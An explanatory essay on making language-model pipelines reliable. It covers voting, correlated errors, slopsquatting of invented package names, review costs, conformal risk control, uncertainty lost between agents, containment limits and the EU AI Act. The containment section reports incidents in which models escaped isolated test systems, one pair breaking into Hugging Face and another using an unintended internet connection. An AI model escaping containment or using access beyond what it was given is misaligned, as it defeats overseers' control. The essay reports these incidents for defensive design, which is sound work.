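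Strictness suits programs whose actions are hard to undo or that protect something valuable. Allman thinks a program should reject a security certificate that contains unexpected characters, which may be a sign of an attack. He also advises programmers to check data from their own company's database, since they can't be sure that every program writing to it is careful. After its outage, Cloudflare also decided to check its own configuration files as strictly as users' files. For the accounting program, strictness means refusing an invoice that fails a check while continuing to process the others.

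When people write the input, being told about only one mistake at a time can be maddening. In *Fail Fast and User Interaction*, Shore suggests finding all the problems in a file and reporting them together.

Language models complicate the choice between strict and tolerant handling of input, both when they receive data and when they produce it. A model tolerates imperfect input whether or not the designer wants it to, so if a wrong guess would be harmful, the designer has to put a strict check in front of the model. One argument for strictness is that rejecting an ordinary program's faulty message encourages a developer to fix the program, which removes the fault for everyone. That argument is weaker when a model produces the message. Rejecting a misread invoice stops that payment, but the model will keep misreading others at the same rate unless somebody uses the rejected cases to improve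 it.

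## Repetition, voting and errors that are not independent

When a designer has no source or rule for a gate to check an output against, another option is to have several copies of a component do the same job and compare their answers. If the copies make different mistakes, the majority will usually be right.

### The majority of three

Suppose three copies of the invoice model read each amount, and the accounting program accepts the majority's reading. Let each copy be wrong with probability p, and assume that an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in another. All three are then wrong with probability p³, and exactly two with probability 3p²(1 − p). The majority therefore errs with probability

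3p² − 2p³.

With p = 1%, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time, so the company's 100 wrong payments a month fall to about 3. Voting helps only if p is below one half. If each copy is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong about 65% of the time.

The formula assumes that the part that counts the votes never fails. The mathematician von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, dropped that assumption. In these lectures, which appeared in print in 1956, every part of a machine can fail, including the voters. If a voter gives the wrong result with probability ε, its output is wrong with probability

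ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³).

With p = 1% and ε = 0.5%, the result is 0.53%, and nearly all of the remaining errors come from the voter.

Von Neumann then asked what happens when the results of each round of votes become the inputs of the next. If ε is below 1/6 and the error rate starts below one half, it settles at a level that depends only on ε, so the output stays better than a coin toss however many rounds there are. That level is slightly above ε when ε is small, but it is about 31% at ε = 15% and approaches 50% as ε nears 1/6. If ε is 1/6 or more, the error rate drifts towards 50%. The limit of 1/6 applies to the most favourable case. Von Neumann's full construction, which also had to compute between votes, needed ε below 0.73%. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, later found the exact limit for one broad class of circuits.

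This reliability requires many copies of each part. Von Neumann considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes that should run for eight hours between errors. He estimated that, with parts that fail 0.5% of the time, it would need 14,000 copies of everything, which he called impractical for the technology of the day. But a quarter more copies would have made it about 1,600 times as reliable. The number of copies also grows slowly with the size of the job. Gacs and Reif (1988) state that replacing n perfect components takes on the order of n log n unreliable ones.

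### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues applied the same idea to a language model in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets one move in a thousand wrong has practically no chance of finishing without an error.

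MAKER uses a separate model call for each move. The prompt contains the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, which goes into the next prompt. The prompt leaves out the earlier conversation, so it contains no long record of mistakes that the model could otherwise continue.

For every move, the software collects answers until one of them is k votes ahead of any other. If the model's accuracy is a and all its wrong answers are the same, the right answer wins with probability

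1 / (1 + ((1 − a)/a)ᵏ).

At 99.9% accuracy and k = 3, the vote fails about once in a billion moves, and the whole job succeeds 99.9% of the time. With an ordinary majority of three, the vote would fail about three times in a million moves, and the job would succeed only about 4% of the time. The stricter rule needs few extra answers, because the first three nearly always agree.

The required lead, k, grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total computation for s steps grows in proportion to s × ln s, much as in von Neumann's circuits. At 99.9% accuracy, going from a million steps to a billion raises k from 3 to 4, so a job a thousand times as long takes about 1,333 times as much computation. This depends on voting after every step. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves, only 37% of the replies would be entirely right, and the computation needed to reach agreement would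 grow exponentially with the number of moves per call.

MAKER also discards any reply that is too long or has the wrong format, and requests another. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. Bad formatting was also a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Discarding such replies hardly changed the average error rate. The main benefit was that the first two votes were both wrong on fewer moves. When the software repaired badly formatted replies instead, the number of such moves was well above what independent errors would produce.

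MAKER made all the moves correctly using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering. But one move, number 10,241, took 18 votes. In both of the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end and took the bottom disk for the top one. It recorded the resulting position differently in each, so the software counted them as separate answers and the wrong vote was split. The right answer was also the most common, and its lead kept growing as the researchers collected more votes.

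### Work that can and cannot be put to a vote

The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The strategy allows exactly one right move at each point, so the software can count identical answers. Each step needs only a short description of the disks. The steps are about equally hard, and the researchers knew in advance how to divide the job. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program can also solve the puzzle. They chose it to test whether a model can carry out a known plan, not whether it can find one.

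Voting is harder to use in much office work. Two good letters to a supplier will rarely match word for word, so counting votes requires a further judgement about whether they mean the same thing. An agent that investigates why a company's accounts don't balance can't list its steps beforehand, because each depends on the result of the one before. And if a model gives a particular wrong answer to a question more often than the right one, adding votes makes the final answer more likely to be wrong.

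In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues let the agents vote on how to divide a task as well as on the answers. The system multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and got about 95% of six-digit problems right. This is a step towards tasks without a prepared plan, but multiplication still has one right answer that software can compare exactly.

Voting also differs from debate, in which models read and criticise each other's answers. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) describes MAKER as an example of the design its theory favours, but notes that the theory doesn't cover debates in general, because the messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong. MAKER's voters never see each other's answers, so one voter's wrong answer can't influence another's.

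### The effect of shared errors

If the three copies of the invoice model made errors independently, voting would leave 3 wrong payments a month. Suppose instead that all the copies share 30% of each copy's errors, perhaps because a stain on the scan makes a 2 look like a 5. The copies are then wrong together on 0.3% of the invoices, and voting can't correct those errors. Their separate errors raise the overall error rate slightly.

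| Arrangement | Wrong results per 10,000 invoices |
|---|---|
| One copy | 100 |
| Majority of 3, independent errors | 3 |
| Majority of 3, 30% of errors shared | 31 |
| Majority of 101, 30% of errors shared | 30 |

Sharing 30% of the errors makes the vote about ten times less reliable, and 98 further copies win back almost nothing.

For amounts, the difference between independent and shared errors is even greater than the table suggests. Two copies that misread an invoice independently will seldom produce the same wrong amount, so there will be no majority and the program can send the invoice to the clerk. Voting therefore exposes most independent errors, but shared errors go undetected because the copies agree.

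### Programs by different authors

Engineers tried to avoid shared errors in ordinary software by having separate teams write the same program, a method called N-version programming. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked alone from the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 tests to count as finished.

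The researchers then ran a million further tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Of the students' 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 would have been expected if the failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

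About half of the faults affected more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent for these angles, but rounding can make their results differ in borderline cases. Others forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Students at both universities made the same mistakes, so a common teacher can't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

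Their counts also show that voting among three programs chosen at random would have cut failures by a factor of 19. A single program failed on average on about 702 tests in a million, while two or more of the three would have failed together on about 37. If failures had been independent, the expected number would have been about 1 in a million, so anyone who relied on the formula that assumes independence would have underestimated the failure rate more than thirtyfold.

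Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application. Some supporters of the method still attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli point out that for systems that must almost never fail, no experiment can be long enough to show that the versions fail independently.

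Some designers use disagreement as an alarm instead of taking a vote. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system with two programs that turned the signals red whenever their results differed. Such a system needs a safe way to stop, and it still misses errors that both programs make in the same way.

### Language models that agree on wrong answers

Language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with the method again. But models from different companies also share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among the 71 models in one collection, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with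 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Among the 349 models in another collection, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when their companies and designs differed. Better models make fewer errors, but a vote among them removes a smaller share of those errors.

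Part of this agreement may come from mistakes in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. Sometimes the models all chose the same answer, and in some cases the answer key was wrong. Errors in the key inflate the measured correlation, but 160 of more than 12,000 questions are too few to explain most of it.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote has no way to identify it. Shared errors may not explain the whole gap between the vote and the best model, because giving the weaker models an equal vote presumably lowered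 the result too.

The same problem affects gates that use a second model as the judge. Kim and colleagues found that a judge tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it makes the same mistake. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company or family.

Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each vote, which may help when the exact wording causes the error. If the cause is a stain on the scanned invoice, rewording won't help, and the second reading has to come from different evidence, such as the purchase order. Pairing a model that reads the invoice with one that reads the order is better than using two excellent models that read the same scan, provided the company didn't copy one document from the other.

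### Package names that models invent

If many copies of a model make the same mistake, an outsider can predict it and prepare for it. Programmers install packages, which are ready-made pieces of software, from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). A model that writes code sometimes names a package that does not exist.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, checked the packages named in 576,000 code samples from 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

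The slip is harmless while the invented name is unregistered, because the installation fails with an error message and the programmer looks for the right package. But registration is free, and neither registry reviews first uploads. Once someone has published a package under that name, the same output from the model installs it without an error message, and the computer may run whatever code it contains. This kind of attack is known as slopsquatting, a term that *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

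Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the measurement with five newer models and the same prompts. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models named did not exist, about the same as for the better commercial models of 2024. The one open model in the test was no longer worse than the others. Earlier versions of the paper reported rates about a quarter higher, partly because they counted some correct code as wrong. Churilov later removed those cases and checked the remaining names against the live registries.

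The five models invented 2,282 different package names, and all five invented 104 of them. Those 104 made up less than 5% of the invented names but 42% of all the times a model named a package that didn't exist. Each appeared about 26 times on average, compared with fewer than 3 for invented names as a whole. Churilov suggests that tutorials and other training material refer to some packages by informal names, which models from different companies then learn.

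Because of this repetition, the average error rate understates the risk. Suppose that 4% of the packages a model names don't exist, and that attackers have registered 1% of the invented names. If they chose those names at random, about one in 2,500 of the packages the model names would be one the attackers had registered. If they chose names as common as the 104, the figure would be about one in 270, even though the model's error rate would still be 4%.

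Few people seem to have taken advantage of this so far. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, or about 1%, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or defenders who wanted to keep attackers from using the names. The registries also block some names. But the models still suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had earlier found and removed malware.

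Checking whether a package exists does not protect against an invented name that an attacker has already registered. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, found that half of the suspicious names their detector flagged were already on PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. The detector's existence check let these names through, but its second layer, a classifier that examines the name and the package's registry details, caught them. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes monitoring package names while the model is still writing. Any method that relies on the registry to separate real names from invented ones has the same weakness. A list of packages that the company has approved is safer, though someone has to maintain it.

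### Unchecked output as a security flaw

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, lists "improper output handling" among the main risks in applications that use language models. The term covers programs that pass a model's output to another component without sufficient checks. OWASP treats this as a vulnerability in the application, even if the model is usually right.

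Other people can influence what a model writes. Programmers have long known not to trust text that a stranger types into a web form, because it may be written to make the program misbehave. A model's output can look like a product of the company's own software, but it depends on the emails, web pages and invoices the model has read. If the next program acts on the output, anyone who can write one of those documents may gain some control over that program.

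The invoice model's error rate of 1% comes from ordinary invoices, whose senders want the company to read them correctly. A fraudster looks for a kind of invoice the model gets wrong and sends only that kind. For those invoices the error rate may be close to 100%, while the monthly average barely moves. Taking a majority of three copies offers little protection, since all three read the same document. Check digits don't help either, because the fraudster's account number is valid. The accounting program needs to compare that number with something the sender can't change, such as the account number the company confirmed with the supplier when they first did business.

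## Deciding which error rate is acceptable and limiting the damage

Clerks, gates and repeated readings cost money, and some wrong outputs still get past them. A designer therefore has to decide which errors are worth paying to prevent and how to limit the harm from the rest.

### When review pays

Multiplying the expected number of wrong outputs that take effect, N × p × (1 − d), by their average cost, c, gives an expected loss of

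N × p × (1 − d) × c.

Suppose a wrong payment costs the company an average of €200 in unrecovered money and staff time, and the clerk's two minutes per invoice cost €1. Without the clerk, 100 wrong payments cost €20,000 a month. With the clerk, 10 wrong payments cost €2,000 and the reading costs €10,000, for a total of €12,000 a month.

In general, if one review costs r, reviewing everything costs N × r and prevents a loss of N × p × d × c. Review pays when

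p × d × c > r.

Here the left side is 0.01 × 0.9 × €200 = €1.80, more than the €1 cost. A better model can lead a sensible company to make more mistakes. If the company buys a model with half the error rate, the left side falls to €0.90, and the clerk's check costs more than it saves. The company would then cut its monthly cost from €12,000 to €10,000 by posting everything directly, but its wrong payments would rise from 10 a month to 50.

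The result also depends on whose costs are included in c. A false finding of fraud in Michigan cost the accused person far more than it cost the agency. An agency that counted only its own costs could easily have concluded that investigators were not worth paying for.

### Rare and expensive errors

An average cost of €200 per error may come from many cheap errors and a few very expensive ones. Suppose an error costs €20 on each of 9,900 small monthly invoices and €18,020 on each of the other 100, which are large. If the model misreads 1% of each kind, the average cost per error is still €200.

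Reviewing a small invoice now prevents an expected loss of €0.18, while reviewing a large one prevents €162. If the clerk reviews only the large invoices, the reviews cost €100, errors on small invoices cost €1,980, and missed errors on large ones cost about €1,802. The total is about €3,882 instead of €12,000.

The detection rate can mislead in the same way. If one error in 100 causes about 90% of the loss, a clerk who misses it but catches the other 99 has a detection rate of 99% but prevents only about 10% of the loss.

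The average is also hard to measure. There is a 37% chance that a month passes without an error on any of the 100 large invoices. Someone who estimated c from that month's records would get €20 and conclude that review is never worth its cost. Even a correct expected loss is the same for a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing €10 million as for a certain loss of €10,000. It makes no sense to treat these as equal if the larger loss would bankrupt the company.

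### What testing can establish

Suppose a company checks n outputs and finds no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the number of error-free trials that show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below p:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

Showing that an error rate is below 1% takes 299 error-free trials. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000, or 125 working days for a clerk who checks 240 invoices a day. If one error turns up in that second test, it takes about 47,000 trials.

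The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If 30,000 test invoices come from 50 suppliers who never change their layouts, they may provide little more evidence than 50 trials. Each new version of the model needs a new test. A test on honest invoices also doesn't measure the error rate on fraudulent ones.

The international standard IEC 61508 is an example of what engineers require when failures can injure people. It sorts safety functions, such as shutting down a boiler when the pressure gets too high, into four safety integrity levels. For functions needed at most once a year, the standard limits the probability of failure on each demand. For those in frequent or continuous use, it limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The table applies the 3/p rule to both.

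| Level | Probability of failure on demand must be below | Error-free trials to show this | Dangerous failures per hour must be below | Failure-free operation to show this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | about 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | about 300 | 1 in 1 million | 340 years |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

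The invoice model works constantly, so its errors should be compared with the hourly limits, even though a 1% error rate may look respectable next to the limits for rare demands. It makes 100 errors a month, or about one every seven hours, which is more than 10,000 times the loosest hourly limit. Few invoice errors are dangerous, so the company has no reason to meet these limits, but a program that opened valves with the same error rate would be far outside them.

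Testing many machines at once takes less time, but 1,000 of them would still need 34 years to show that they meet the strictest hourly limit. For software, the standard relies mainly on prescribed methods of design and checking.

### Holding back uncertain outputs

A company can give every output a confidence score, let the program act on those that reach a set threshold, and send the rest to a person. Researchers call this selective prediction.

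Suppose the company posts the 9,000 invoices with the highest scores, of which 18 are wrong, and the clerk reads the other 1,000, of which 82 are wrong. The clerk misses about 8 of those, so about 26 wrong payments go out, which cost €5,240 at the original average of €200 each. With €1,000 for reading, the total is €6,240, about half the cost of reading everything. The company saves money because, by the review formula, reading a low-scoring invoice prevents an expected loss of €14.76, while reading a high-scoring one costs €1 and prevents only €0.36.

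In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv showed how to use a sample of checked outputs to choose the threshold so that, with a stated confidence such as 95%, the error rate among accepted outputs stays below a chosen limit. The sample must be drawn independently from the same population as the live outputs. If the scores are poor, the program may accept hardly any outputs.

Confidence scores are unreliable when a model is confidently wrong. One way to compute them is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ. *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses such scores to control a team of agents. Like a majority vote, this method misses any error that the model makes every time.

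### Conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) introduced another method, which limits the average of any bounded loss. The user chooses a loss, a limit α, and a setting λ whose higher values make the program more cautious. For the invoices, λ can be the confidence threshold, and the loss can be 1 if the program posts a wrong amount and 0 otherwise.

The company takes n past invoices whose correct amounts it knows. For each possible threshold, it counts the wrong amounts, k, that the program would have posted. It then picks the lowest threshold at which

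(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 1,999 past invoices and a limit of 0.2%, k can be at most 3. With fewer than 499 invoices, the program would have to hold back everything, even if its record were perfect.

The 1 added to the numerator is the largest possible loss on the next invoice, whose correct amount nobody knows yet. The proof relies on the invoices being exchangeable, which *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines as having a joint distribution that stays the same when their order changes. The next invoice is therefore as likely as any past one to be among the few whose errors go undetected, so its expected loss is at most α.

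This guarantee is an average over both the next invoice and the choice of past invoices, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out. A company with an unlucky sample of past invoices could therefore choose a threshold that lets wrong postings exceed 0.2% of invoices for as long as it stays in use. In this example, the limit is also a share of all invoices, including those the program doesn't post. If the program posts only a tenth of them, up to 2% of the amounts it posts may be wrong.

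The loss must also never rise as the program becomes more cautious. A loss that counts only wrong postings meets this condition, but one that includes the clerk's wages does not, because the clerk must read more invoices when the program holds more back. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that the average loss can then exceed the limit by an amount on the order of √(log m / n), where m is the number of settings considered. With m = 100 thresholds and n = 2,000 invoices, this expression is about 5 percentage points, far more than a limit of 0.2%.

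Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) warns that real data may violate it. A new supplier, a redesigned invoice or a fraudster would violate it, and an agent can too if its actions change what it sees next. The company then has to choose the threshold again from recent invoices, so somebody must keep checking a sample.

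### Whether uncertainty survives a handoff

A later component can hold back a doubtful output only if it receives some indication that the output is doubtful. Suppose the invoice model gives 1,250.00 a probability of 51% and 1,520.00 a probability of 49%. The record it passes on contains "1250.00", just as it would if the model were certain. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such handoffs make fragile decisions look more reliable than they are, because a complete and well-formed record appears trustworthy.

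Measuring confidence again later in the chain does not solve the problem, because a threshold on the last agent's confidence will miss doubts that arose earlier. *Lost in Communication* tested pairs of agents in which one, the orchestrator, relayed the other's reply. It applied four standard measures of uncertainty to both agents, using three openly available models and tasks that included recalling facts, estimating quantities and using tools. The two agents' uncertainty correlated only weakly, even when the relayed content was fixed. This is understandable, since an agent can be quite sure that it has passed on a message correctly while the message itself is doubtful.

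Expressing the doubt in words may not help either. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had Gemini 3.0 Flash relay a text 100 times in each chain, telling it each time to share the important parts with the next agent. In a news article about library renovations, hedged wording had a half-life of one pass, while the name of the city always survived.

Another test started with ten texts on artificial sweeteners that ranged from very tentative to extremely assertive (2.4 to 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10). By the end, all ten had converged on about 4.4, so readers could tell almost nothing from the wording about how certain the original had been.

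Few pipelines have 100 stages. The instruction to share only the important parts also encouraged the model to drop qualifications. In the library test, the article shrank from 195 words to about 50. A pipeline can avoid this kind of loss if the confidence score is in a separate field that ordinary code copies unchanged.

A confidence score alone may still not be enough. *LProp* (2026) notes that a score does not include the alternatives a later agent would need to revise a decision. "51% sure of 1,250.00" is much less useful to the clerk than "either 1,250.00 or 1,520.00". *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes a further risk, that a score is passed on but loses its connection to what it qualified. For instance, a confidence of 99% in the supplier's name might end up attached to the whole record.

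Shi and colleagues propose passing part of the model's internal state to the next component. In their small test, this preserved more information about uncertainty than a score or a written explanation did. The method requires access to the model's internal state and a next component that can use it, so it would not work if the next component were an accounting program.

*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) uses the messages that agents exchange to estimate the risk of error. The method learns separately how an exchange affects the receiver's risk when the sender is right and when it is wrong, so it can account for a receiver that corrects a mistake. In tests on mathematical and medical questions, it gave a wrong final answer a higher risk score than a right one between 49% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for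 guessing. The lowest result was for the smallest model on medical questions. The method works only after the receiver has replied, so it can be used to hold back an answer but not to prevent an action that the receiver has already taken.

### Limiting what a wrong output can do

Containment means limiting how far and how fast the effects of a wrong output can spread, and how hard they are to undo. Unlike selective prediction, it doesn't require anyone to know which outputs are wrong.

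Staged rollout limits how many cases a faulty update affects. Suppose the company posts 500 invoices a day, an update to the model makes 20% of the amounts wrong, and somebody notices after two days. If all the invoices went through the new version, 200 payments would be wrong, at a cost of €40,000. If only 5% did, 10 payments would be wrong, at a cost of €2,000.

A small trial also takes longer to reveal rare faults. At 25 invoices a day, the trial reaches a 95% chance of including an error within a day if the error rate is 20%, but takes six days if it is 2%. The trial has to include the kind of input that triggers the fault, which Google's gradual release in 2025 did not.

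Limiting the size of each action caps the cost of any one error, which is the best protection against a few very expensive errors. If a person must approve every payment above €10,000, a misplaced decimal point can't make the program send €1 million on its own. Many small payments could still add up to €1 million, so the program also needs a limit on the daily total.

Making actions reversible limits the damage from an error and gives people time to find it. The accounting program could schedule payments for two days later and send each supplier a notice. A database could hide deleted records for a month before erasing them. Suppliers would then wait longer for their money, and the company would pay for extra storage.

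An automatic cut-off stops a program when something measurable departs too far from normal. Suppose that on about 1% of invoices, or 5 a day, the items don't add up to the amount the model read, and posting stops if this happens 15 times in one day. If mismatches are independent, chance alone would trigger the cut-off less than once in ten years. A fault that raised the rate to 5% would have about a 99% chance of triggering it the same day. A fault that only doubled the rate would have about an 8% chance on any given day, so it could continue for weeks. The cut-off also does harm if it stops too much, as the UK flight-plan software did.

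These limits have to operate outside the program they restrict, because an agent that can change its own spending limit is not bound by it. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes several incidents in which models escaped the isolated systems meant to contain them. In one, two OpenAI models escaped through a previously unknown security flaw and then broke into Hugging Face. Another model, Kimi K3, used an internet connection that its testers had not meant to provide. A designer should therefore have several independent limits and test each of them, because any one may have a gap.

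### Automation that keeps systems healthy

Some companies may also use agents to repair failures. Boris Tane, who has founded a company for this purpose, proposes that agents respond first when a computer system breaks down and call a person only if they can't fix it. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, objects that automation added to keep a system working also makes it more complex and so harder for people to understand, which matters most when the automation can't handle a problem.

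He expects agents to resolve many incidents, but he worries about the rare one that is too complex for them, in which they try to repair the system, make it worse and keep trying. The people who step in then have to understand both the original problem and everything the agents have done since, perhaps while the agents are still acting. He doubts that better models will help, because he expects their behaviour to become more complex without becoming more human. An engineer quoted by TechTarget makes the related point that an agent can make one wrong decision and then worsen the situation by acting on it.

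Hochstein is making a prediction and cites no outage that happened in quite this way, but the earlier failures include simpler versions of what he describes. The UK's backup flight-plan system repeated the main system's failure within seconds, and when Google's programs restarted, they overloaded the database they needed.

One reply is that a safeguard can be much simpler than the system it limits. A daily payment limit has few possible states, so engineers can test all of them, as Parnas said they could with older discrete systems. An agent that diagnoses faults can't be tested this way. A company that uses one could let it restart one server at a time, with at most two attempts. Its permissions would then expire, and a person would receive a record of what it did. The agent would not decide when to call for help, and it couldn't interfere with the person who takes over.

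The limit rules out a third attempt that might have worked. It also answers only part of the objection. Two repairs can do serious damage, and staff who see only the hardest incidents will get little practice on ordinary ones. Agents are worth using for this work only if the many short outages they prevent outweigh the rare long ones they prolong. A few good months aren't enough to judge this, because they may include none of the long outages.

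### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act does not generally require a person to read each output before it takes effect. But when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

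Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout a system's life, and providers must state that level in the instructions for use, as EU AI Regulation Decoded's *What Article 15 actually asks for* explains. The article sets no maximum error rate, but it calls for systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Providers may achieve this with backups or fail-safe plans, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*.

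The provision on feedback loops applies only to systems that continue to learn after they go into use. It requires providers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Two pricing programs with fixed rules, like those of the Amazon booksellers, can also form a feedback loop, but the provision would not cover them even if they were otherwise high-risk.

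These duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. They will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and to systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. Machinery is now handled separately through its own safety law, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes.

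The stand-alone category includes systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. It also includes systems that public bodies use to make decisions about welfare benefits. But software that only applies rules written by people, as Robodebt's averaging did, probably doesn't count as AI under the Act. A model that reads supplier invoices would normally fall outside the high-risk category, so the company would have to set its own limit on errors.
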